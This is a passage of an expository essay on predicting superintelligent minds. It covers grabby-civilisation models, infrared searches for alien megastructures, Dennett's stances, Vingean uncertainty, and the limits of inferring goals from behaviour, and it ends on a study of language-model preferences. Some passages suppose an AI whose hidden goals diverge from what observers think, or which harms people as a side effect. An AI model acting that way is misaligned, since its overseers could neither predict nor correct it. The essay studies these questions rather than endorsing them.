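The power $n$ comes from the number of "hard steps" between dead matter and advanced life, such as the origin of the first cell. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete all of them in time, the steps take about equally long on average, however much they differ in difficulty, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth has about 5.4 billion years in which complex life could develop. With $e$ hard steps, each gap should last

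$$\frac{5.4}{e+1}\ \text{billion years}$$

The Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which implies 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues choose 6 as a cautious middle value. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of completing them all by 64.

To estimate $k$, they treat humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They don't assume that humans will become grabby. They compare this to someone on an unfamiliar planet judging its gravity from how high she could jump, without jumping.

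The estimate of $s$ depends on what observers can see before colonists reach them. Suppose a grabby civilisation begins a billion light-years away and expands at a third of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after 1 billion years and its colonists after 3 billion, so we could watch it grow for 2 billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, the colonists arrive only about 110 million years after the light. If such civilisations are common and expand slowly, we should probably see some, but if they expand fast, most places from which anyone could see them are already occupied, and a new civilisation like ours will usually see none.

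With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other to be active in our galaxy now only if there are more than 10 million of them for every grabby one.

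The empty sky doesn't confirm any of this, because Hanson and colleagues use it to estimate the speed of expansion. A universe with no aliens would look the same. Their independent evidence is that humans seem to have appeared very early. Some stars will shine about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, and the chance of completing the hard steps rises steeply with time. More than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless $n$ is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because once they have filled the universe, there is no empty space left where new civilisations can arise.

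Other behaviour could explain the same fact. Haussler (2018), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, suggests that civilisations will soon form a communication network that greets newcomers before they begin to wonder whether they are alone. He divides the first half of the energy available for life in the Local Group into 100 equal periods and places humanity in the earliest. Without a network, a species that wonders as we do could live in any of the 100. With an early network, it could live only in the earliest, so

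$$\frac{P(\text{network}\mid\text{we wonder early})}{P(\text{no network}\mid\text{we wonder early})} \approx 100 \times \frac{P(\text{network})}{P(\text{no network})}$$

Someone who initially thought a network 1,000 times less likely than none should now think it only 10 times less likely. Haussler admits that this falls far short of proof. The hypothesis that conquerors filled the Local Group early would also become 100 times more likely relative to none. So even if our early date needs explaining, we can't use it to predict whether later minds will want to conquer their neighbours or talk to them.

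The assumption that some civilisations expand is based on an analogy with life on Earth, where species, cultures and organisations have tended to spread into empty territory when they could. Hanson and colleagues add that individual motives hardly matter once selection operates, but they concede that such tendencies are not "iron laws of nature". Their model requires only a few civilisations to expand, so it gives no reason to expect that the next superintelligence will.

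### Why large energy use should show

A civilisation that runs on starlight can't make the energy disappear. Unless it stores the energy or sends it away in another form, it has to radiate as much as it takes in. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe this budget with four quantities, each a fraction of the available starlight. In balance,

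$$\alpha + \epsilon = \gamma + \nu$$

where $\alpha$ is the starlight absorbed, $\epsilon$ is energy from other sources, $\gamma$ is waste heat, and $\nu$ is energy disposed of in other ways. Waste heat from machinery at temperature $T$ is brightest at a wavelength of about $2{,}900/T$ micrometres. At 300 kelvin this is roughly 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, where ordinary stars are faint.

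A search for waste heat needs fewer assumptions about motives than a search for radio messages, because it can succeed even if nobody wants to contact us. But it can find only minds that use a large share of the available energy, so its success still depends on what minds want.

Griffith and colleagues searched for civilisations that use most of the starlight in a galaxy. A spacefaring civilisation could probably cross its galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, so most galaxies should be either untouched or full. They used data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometres. They began with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point, removed artefacts and contamination from our own galaxy, and checked the images by eye. This left a catalogue of 563 of the reddest sources. They modelled each galaxy as a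 mixture of old stars and waste heat, and calculated how much waste heat would account for its infrared light.

Of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appeared large enough in the sky for the test, none had $\gamma$ above 0.85, and 50 had $\gamma$ above 0.5. The only earlier published search of this kind covered 163 galaxies. Griffith and colleagues presume that the 50 are galaxies forming many stars, where dust absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared, but they hadn't rigorously verified this. Because the calculation counts infrared from natural dust as possible waste heat, its results are upper limits.

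If the 100,000 galaxies are a fair sample, finding none above 85% implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 contain such a civilisation. The result is much less informative about civilisations that use less starlight. One that took 10% of its galaxy's starlight could easily be mistaken for dust, though even a few per cent would stand out in a dust-free galaxy.

### Seven odd stars

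A civilisation that has enclosed only part of one star would be too faint to find in another galaxy, so *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) looked for partial Dyson spheres near the Sun. Such a structure would dim its star and add a mid-infrared glow. The team combined the WISE, Gaia and 2MASS catalogues and compared the stars with 220,745 simulated ones, whose shells had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin and blocked at least a tenth of the light.

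| Stage of the search | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years and in all three catalogues | About 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Close match to a simulated shell | 11,243 |
| Not inside a nebula, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No sign of being young, variable or double | 5,137 |
| Infrared signal clearly above the noise | 368 |
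| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the 361 stars that failed the final inspection, 328 overlapped with another object in the image. The seven that passed, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. In more detailed fits, the modelled shells cover 3 to 16% of the star and have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin.

Suazo and colleagues called it premature to conclude that these stars have Dyson spheres. They calculated that a partial shell would have the same brightness as a thin disc of warm dust, so brightness alone can't distinguish them. Dust is a doubtful explanation, because astronomers have confirmed very few dusty discs around red dwarfs and none this bright. But a distant galaxy directly behind a star can also supply the extra infrared. The team estimated the chance of this at 1.1 in 100,000 per star, based on the number of suitable galaxies in the sky. Across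 the roughly 200,000 stars with good infrared measurements, that makes about two false candidates.

Follow-up work has favoured background galaxies as the explanation. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) compared the seven candidates' positions with five radio surveys and found radio sources within 5 arcseconds of A, B and G. WISE blurs together objects about 6 arcseconds apart, so a galaxy that close could easily brighten the star's image. The proposed sources are hot dust-obscured galaxies, which shine strongly in the infrared but are faint in visible light. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) examined the source near G with two networks of linked radio telescopes, e-MERLIN and the European VLBI Network, and raised the possibility that all seven candidates are ordinary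 red dwarfs with such galaxies behind them.

The widest check so far, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), covers nine candidates, including three later ones called H, I and J. It uses Gaia's measurements of each star's motion to work out where the star was when WISE observed it, then tests whether the infrared light came from there. It also searches older, deeper images for hidden neighbours.

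| Candidate | Evidence that something else supplies the infrared |
|---|---|
| A | Suggestive: a nearby radio source |
| B | Significant: a radio source at almost the same position |
| C | Significant: a near-infrared companion 3.59 arcseconds away |
| D, I | No obvious sign |
| E, F, H, J | Marginal |
| G | A radio source about 5 arcseconds away, present in several surveys |

If all seven original candidates turn out to be background galaxies, the estimate of 2.2 was probably too low, because an average of 2.2 would produce seven or more less than 1% of the time. Even a forecast about ordinary galaxies, in this case how often they will be mistaken for Dyson spheres, can be wrong by enough to matter.

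### Nature or a mind?

Candidate D shows how hard it is to decide whether a mind caused an odd signal. Bayes' rule compares how often each cause would produce what astronomers saw:

$$\frac{P(\text{mind}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{nature}\mid\text{signal})} = \frac{p \times q}{b}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of stars that host a superintelligence, $q$ is the chance that such a mind builds a shell the search can detect, and $b$ is the chance that nature produces the same signal. Suazo and colleagues' figure for background galaxies gives $b = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Nobody knows $p$, so suppose it is one in a million.

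$q$ depends on what minds want. It might be 90% if nearly all of them want as much energy as possible, or 0.1% if most have goals that a small power station could meet.

Suppose a sharper image of D shows no galaxy behind it, and such an image would miss a galaxy only 1 time in 100. This result divides $b$ by 100.

| Assumed goals | $q$ | Chance of a mind, given the infrared signal | Chance of a mind, after the clear image |
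|---|---|---|---|
| As much energy as possible | 90% | 7.6% | 89% |
| Modest needs | 0.1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |

Two astronomers could agree about the image, the galaxies and the number of minds, yet one would announce a probable discovery and the other would dismiss it. Better telescopes could narrow their disagreement by reducing $b$, but the remaining natural explanations would limit how far $b$ could fall. Suazo and colleagues report that bright, warm dust surrounds about 1 in 10,000 old stars. If the same were true of red dwarfs, the probability of a mind given the clear image would fall from 89% to 0.9%, even for the astronomer who expects minds to want as much energy as possible.

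A signal that no known natural process could produce would be more persuasive, but astronomers don't know every natural process. The same equation applies to a star that looks normal. A mind that wanted only to watch its star, or to leave it alone, would produce no signal.

### What an empty sky can mean

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the fact that space near us seems dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of producing life that lasts and spreads. Hanson calls the obstacles along the way the great filter, and nobody knows whether humanity has already passed the worst of them.

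The waste-heat search can't locate the obstacle either. Let $a$ be the fraction of galaxies in which technological minds arise, $e$ the chance that one of them then takes over most of the galaxy's starlight, and $d$ the chance that the result shows up in the infrared bands searched. The search limits only their product:

$$a \times e \times d < 3 \times 10^{-5}$$

The limit is consistent with minds arising in one galaxy in a million and always expanding, arising in every galaxy and almost never expanding, or filling every galaxy and being nearly impossible to see. These possibilities imply very different things about what a superintelligence would do.

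If there are no other civilisations, we can't learn anything about goals from the sky, because there were no choices to observe. *Eternity in six hours* makes their absence harder to explain. If civilisations can travel between galaxies, we can't explain the lack of visitors just by supposing that our own galaxy has no others. Life would have to be rare across a much larger region, or cosmic disasters would have to destroy it regularly.

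The selection argument counts against the idea that minds exist but never expand. If 1,000 minds arise in a galaxy and each independently has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But minds may not choose independently. The first to arise might stop the others, or every sufficiently capable mind might discover the same reason not to expand. An empty sky would then be evidence of a regularity in the behaviour of superintelligences, though astronomers couldn't tell what the regularity was.

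Minds could also expand without leaving the signs that astronomers have looked for. A shell around a Sun-like star, at about 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, would have a temperature of 30 kelvin and glow most strongly near 100 micrometres, far outside the WISE bands. A civilisation that stayed dormant until the universe cooled would give off almost no heat while it waited. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of galaxies. If expansion can be this hard to detect, failed searches show only that conspicuous civilisations are rare or absent.

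Hanson's own work shows that competitive selection does little to determine what expansion looks like. In the 2021 model, expanding civilisations visibly transform the space they occupy. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the winners use up whatever supports rapid growth but leave starlight and gas clouds mostly untouched, because large engineering projects take too long to yield benefits. A colonisation wave could therefore have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left the Sun as a rare unsettled oasis in a quiet region. Hanson acknowledges that later, slower waves might use what the first one left, so the quiet might not last.

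Some of these possibilities would leave other evidence. If a fast wave passed this way, astronomers should find a distant wall of fresh activity, a shortage of whatever resources support the fastest growth, and perhaps abandoned mines or launchers. If grabby civilisations change the look of their regions only slightly, careful surveys might reveal long circular borders in the sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recommends more searches for artefacts, including a proposed search for alien technology in detailed images of the Moon. One abandoned probe there would prove that somebody had expanded, even if no galaxy showed unexplained heat.

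## Predicting where a mind will steer without predicting its steps

Physics, usefulness and competition leave a superintelligence's final goal largely undetermined. But a forecaster who knew the goal could predict a good deal without tracking any particles. Goal-based prediction means forecasting an outcome from what an agent wants and how capable it is, without tracing its steps. People do this when they expect a friend to turn up for dinner without knowing which streets she will take.

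### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, a forecaster works out the next move from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. This is law-based prediction, and Dennett says it would work in principle, though the number of variables would overwhelm anyone who tried. From the design stance, she ignores the physical details, assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, and follows its program. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent: she asks what its goals are and what information it has, then looks for the most sensible move. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term for states such as beliefs and desires, which are about something.)

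Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent did better to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

Each shortcut relies on an extra assumption. In a later essay, *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This works as long as the clock isn't broken. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, the forecaster has to go back to using physics. The intentional stance also assumes that the agent chooses well, so it can fail when an agent is tired, forgetful or badly designed.

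The Game of Life, a toy world that Dennett discusses in *Real Patterns* (1991), shows how much calculation the shortcuts save. It is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer and program it to play chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-copying machine that includes such a computer. Predicting a grid of that size from the physical stance, by applying the rule to every cell, takes some 10 trillion small calculations per tick, and a chess move would take many ticks. A forecaster who realises that the pattern is playing chess can instead predict its next move by looking for a good one. She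 will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break it.

Dennett argues in *True Believers* that even someone who could do all the calculations would have a use for the concepts of belief and desire. He gives a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians watch Wall Street as a swarm of particles, and their physics is so good that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have dialled differently, or a colleague could have made the call, and the market would have reacted in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires.

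The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* about an animal that looks for food in many different ways. He doubts that physiology alone would reveal what those ways have in common. The Martians could recalculate the market for every possible way of placing the order and get the same result each time, but they would still need some reason to group those movements together.

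Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

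### The champion and the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what someone can predict about a much better thinker. He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the best move he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes only his forecast of the result, not his forecast of any move. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

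Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

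Being unsure of a smarter agent's actions but confident of their result is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a realistic story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. *Vinge's Law*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, generalizes this difficulty into the rule that characters can't be much smarter than their authors.

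The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies the idea to AI. Its example is Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than Yudkowsky and Soares. They can't predict its moves against them, but they can easily predict that it will win. They conclude that as AI systems become smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward.

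### Many games, one likely result

Suppose that Kasparov has three plausible moves at each of 40 turns. Even if we knew all of his opponent's replies in advance, there would be

$$3^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

possible paths through the game. Dennett thinks a typical position offers perhaps half a dozen moves with anything to be said for them, which would raise the number to about 10³¹.

Now suppose that one of the three moves at every turn is a blunder that loses the game, and that we can't tell which one. About a trillion paths (2⁴⁰) avoid every blunder. If Kasparov always recognises the blunders, we can predict that he won't lose by blundering, even though we don't know which of those paths he will follow.

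Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* brings out what is odd about this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. It chooses each move at random, using the probabilities that we would give to the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. In the example, we would give each of the three moves a probability of one-third for either program, so our forecasts of their next moves would always be identical. Yet if Deep Blue always avoids the blunders, it will get through all 40 turns safely, while RandomBlue's chance of doing so is

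$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{40} \approx 9 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1 in 11 million.

Our beliefs about the two programs differ only in how we expect their moves to be connected to the result. The rules of chess determine where every move can lead, but nobody can work it all out, so it is informative to know that a player has searched further than we have. If Deep Blue makes a move that we thought unlikely, we should become less hopeful of beating it, because it has probably found something we missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue should make us more hopeful. A Laplacean intelligence could calculate every consequence, so it would have no gap between its forecasts of the moves and of the result.

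Chess players already use a formula that predicts results without mentioning moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past games. If one player is rated $D$ points above another, her expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
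| 800 | 0.99 |

A longer contest can unfold in more ways, but its result is easier to predict. Ignoring draws, a player who wins 76% of her games will win a 21-game match about 99.5% of the time.

### How the two kinds of prediction differ

| | Law-based prediction | Goal-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster must know | The laws, the present state and anything that will interfere | What the agent wants, and whether it can get it in these surroundings |
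| What she can predict | The state at any moment on the way | The result, and few of the steps |
| What a disturbance does | It changes the path, so she must add it to the calculation | It changes the path, but often not the result |
| Where her reasoning starts | The present | The outcome the agent prefers |

Yudkowsky illustrates ordinary prediction with a model of the solar system that runs forward step by step. One commenter under his essay objects that astronomers also skip the intermediate steps. They describe a planet's orbit around the Sun with a few numbers and put the date into a formula, then add corrections for the pull of the other planets. For a planet and the Sun alone, the calculation uses

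$$M_0 + \frac{2\pi t}{P} = E - e\sin E$$

where $P$ is the planet's year, $e$ measures how elongated its orbit is, $M_0$ records where it started, and $E$ is an angle that gives its position at time $t$. Solving this for a date a million years ahead takes about as much work as solving it for tomorrow.

The commenter is right that law-based prediction needn't go step by step. Laplace's theory of Jupiter and Saturn used formulas of this general kind, though Laskar's computer did work step by step. But Yudkowsky's essay allows for such shortcuts. He describes a coin that starts heads up and turns over every minute. After 100 minutes it will show heads, because 100 is even, and nobody needs to imagine 100 turns. The same rule gives the face after 37 minutes, just as the astronomer's formula gives the planet's position on any date in between. The passenger is confident about the airport, but that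 gives him no comparable way to work out what his friend will do at the third junction. So the two kinds of prediction still differ in whether the forecaster can fill in the steps she skipped.

The same commenter argues that knowing the result without the steps isn't mysterious. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many visitors he has. This is a good objection to treating the airport case as special to intelligence, because goal-based prediction works for any system that keeps correcting its course, including some whose wiring an engineer fully understands.

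An ending can be predictable without a goal behind it. Another commenter notes that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can calculate its path. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that if the ball's position is uncertain by the width of an atom, the uncertainty grows fivefold with each collision and reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12. But if someone blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest against the barrier, whereas the friend may drive several miles away from the airport to reach an open bridge if floods close the road. We can also predict that the ball will fall from the probabilities at each bumper, but we can't predict that Kasparov will win from our probabilities for his moves.

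Physicists sometimes reason from endpoints too. They can find a light ray's path between a lamp and an eye by comparing how long light would take along nearby routes. But they need to know beforehand where the eye is, whereas a goal-based forecaster works out the endpoint from what the agent wants.

### Where goal-based prediction fails

A friend's skill as a driver makes it safe to predict that he will get his passenger to the airport on time only if he wants the passenger to catch the flight. If he secretly wants the passenger to stay another week, the same skill makes it nearly certain that they will arrive too late. A mistake about the goal therefore distorts the prediction more when the agent is more capable, and finding out what a mind wants may be very hard.

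A forecaster can also choose a goal that fits the facts but predicts nothing new. Dennett jokes that a lectern behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would. Similarly, an astronomer could explain a superintelligence that never left home by saying it loved its star, or one that crossed the galaxy by saying it loved travel. Neither explanation would help unless it also predicted something else the mind did.

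Forecasters may also overestimate what an agent can do. Chaos limits some kinds of skill for any intelligence, as AI Impacts argues in its discussion of skill ceilings. Suppose a superintelligence wants a pinball to strike 20 bumpers in a chosen order, but can't touch the ball after launching it. Even if we knew its goal exactly, we would have no good reason to expect it to succeed.

For most tasks, nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to such a ceiling. Chess players earn their ratings over many games, but the first mind to try lifting gas off the Sun would have no earlier attempts to base a rating on. Forecasters would have to judge from its record on other tasks and from what physics allows.

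Opposition weakens the forecast even when the agent is as capable as we supposed. When two players have equal ratings, the Elo formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, so knowing that both want to win doesn't help us predict who will. The same problem arises if superintelligences have rivals of equal strength.

The method is also poor at predicting side effects. Yudkowsky's passenger can't predict whether the car will splash someone waiting at a particular bus stop, and a spectator sure that Kasparov will win can't say whether he will still have his queen. A forecaster sure that someone will keep the Earth habitable can't tell whether they will do it by changing the Sun. Side effects are easier to predict when they affect the goal. The driver will probably avoid a crash, for instance, because it would make his passenger late.

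A chess program's moves have side effects only on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong program might do there, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no such boundary, and what happened to people might itself be a side effect. A forecaster might correctly predict that it would prove the theorems it set out to prove, and still not know whether it would leave people enough farmland.

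### Whether intelligence makes a mind harder to predict

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that intelligence is exactly what makes a system hard to predict. They argue that if a much less intelligent system could easily predict what an agent would do, the agent would arguably not be very intelligent.

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move herself, so a weaker player can't always predict its moves. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader asks whether someone could do so by working through the program's calculations on paper. In principle she could, because the program's instructions determine its moves, and with enough paper she would play as well as Deep Blue. But if the program examined 100 million positions before moving, and she worked through one a minute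 without sleeping, predicting that move would take her 190 years.

More skill can also make moves easier to predict. When a position offers checkmate in one move, a champion will almost certainly play it, but a beginner may miss it and do nearly anything. In noughts and crosses, many adults already know the best moves, so a superintelligence playing well couldn't surprise them much. Arbital allows for this exception in very simple, closed domains. Predictability also depends on the forecaster's tools. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that gives each legal chess move a probability, based partly on the value strong chess programs assign to it. If better players choose the highly valued moves more often, someone with such a program can predict a grandmaster more easily than a novice. A superintelligence is hard to predict in this way only for people without a comparable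 machine to consult.

Predicting results is different, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that it is enough to know an AI system's goal. They answer that this assumes most of what a forecaster needs to find out. Let $g$ be the chance that we have the goal right and $c$ the chance that an agent with that goal achieves it. If the outcome is very unlikely otherwise, its probability is roughly

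$$g \times c$$

Greater intelligence pushes $c$ towards 1 but does not by itself raise $g$. If we are 99% sure of the goal, an agent that improves from a 50% to a 99% chance of success raises our forecast from about 50% to 98%. If we are only 20% sure, the same improvement raises it from 10% to about 20%. The supplement's claim that smarter systems have more predictable destinations is therefore correct when the goal is known, but it helps little when we don't know the goal.

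Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no single procedure can judge the safety of every possible AI system. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. No procedure can do this. Somebody could in theory build an AI system that runs any program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops, so a procedure that could judge the safety of every AI system would also solve the halting problem. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave like a calculator, yet engineers still make reliable calculators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this limit on the result, but add that very intelligent systems, unlike calculators, could probably run any program, so their makers still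 have to show that they are safe.

Their own argument concerns deliberation, or weighing reasons to reach a decision. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If people had a fairly simple method for predicting whether an agent would ever do something harmful, a sufficiently intelligent agent could apply it to itself and learn the answer before deliberating. This contradicts their assumption, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

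This argument depends largely on the word "certain", and forecasters rarely need certainty. Kasparov can't know his twentieth move against Mr G before he has thought about it, but he can be fairly confident before the game that he will win. A parent can be almost sure that she won't poison her children's dinner, although she hasn't yet decided what to cook. Both still have to decide how to achieve their goals, but the goals stay the same.

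The argument is stronger if deliberation can also change the goal. Agents usually have reason to preserve their goals, but there are exceptions, and this may not apply to a mind that has never settled what it wants. Kasparov can be confident that he will beat Mr G without being confident that he will still want to play chess after a few years of thinking about his life.

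## How far a mind's goals can be read from its behaviour or its making

A forecast based on a mind's goals is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of those goals. We can infer goals from behaviour only if we assume something about how they lead to actions, and we can't establish that assumption from behaviour alone. For example, if someone walks to the kitchen at noon every day and eats, we can infer that she probably likes to have lunch because we assume that she tends to act on what she wants.

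### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, so a planner and a reward function fit the observations whenever

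$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function can fit every policy, because for any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. A woman who goes to the kitchen for lunch might hate food, if her planner produces that behaviour regardless of what she wants.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't work here, although scientists usually use it to deal with far-fetched explanations like this. To see why, suppose a machine can spend the next year in one of three ways, and it chooses to protect a reef.

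| Option | Value under $R$ | Value under $-R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a reef | 5 | −5 |
| Prove theorems | 2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A perfect maximiser of $R$ picks the reef because it has the highest number in the middle column, and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ picks it because it has the lowest number in the last column. The option with the highest $R$ always has the lowest $-R$, so no experiment on the machine's choices could distinguish the two. We can't distinguish them by simplicity either, because a programmer could turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

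Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. The programs for both need little more than a description of the agent's policy.

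A believable account of a person needs much more detail, because it has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include many facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a believable account.

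### When the ambiguity matters to a forecaster

A forecaster who knew an agent's whole policy could predict everything it did without knowing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them. Such a machine would do great harm if it mistook a minimiser for a maximiser, but the forecaster could make the same mistake and still predict every action correctly.

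The mistake becomes serious when the agent improves. Suppose engineers build a successor to the reef machine that has the same goal and plans perfectly. If the first machine was trying to maximise $R$, the successor will protect the reef too. But if the first machine was trying to maximise $-R$ and planned so badly that it always got the lowest value of $-R$, the successor will switch itself off. Anyone who studies weak systems to predict stronger ones therefore has to separate a system's goal from how well it plans.

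Forecasters also see how an agent behaves in only a few of the environments it could face. A system that proves theorems for customers might want the theorems or the customers' approval, and it would do the same work until it could get one without the other. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observers could resolve this kind of ambiguity for a perfectly rational agent by watching it in every possible environment.

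### Assuming rationality or looking inside

The usual reply is to assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. Economists do this when they infer people's preferences from what they buy. A common method in machine learning allows for random mistakes and assumes that an agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better option. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the agent chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An observer can work backwards from these frequencies to the differences between the rewards.

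The formula alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because replacing $R$ with $-R$ and $\beta$ with $-\beta$ gives the same frequencies. The observer still has to assume that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that the agent tends to get what it wants.

The method also treats consistent mistakes as preferences. If a commuter misses her train nine mornings out of ten because she underestimates the walk, the formula implies that she prefers missing it, by a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units of reward. Some researchers try to avoid this by modelling particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

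A superintelligence would probably make fewer consistent mistakes than a commuter, so it is safer to assume that it acts rationally. But Vingean uncertainty makes its mistakes harder to spot, because a forecaster who can't follow a smarter agent's plan can't easily tell a mistake from a move she hasn't understood.

Another reply is that we can look inside the system. The proof covers only behaviour, so evidence about the machinery can rule out explanations that behaviour alone can't. If engineers opened the reef machine and found a stored list of actions, they would have little reason to say that it wanted anything. If they found a program that scored each option and chose the highest-scoring one, they could reasonably treat the scores as its rewards. Such evidence is much harder to find in a neural network, which consists of many numbers that nobody set by hand.

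### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in both the behaviour and the making of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each model most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

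They gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

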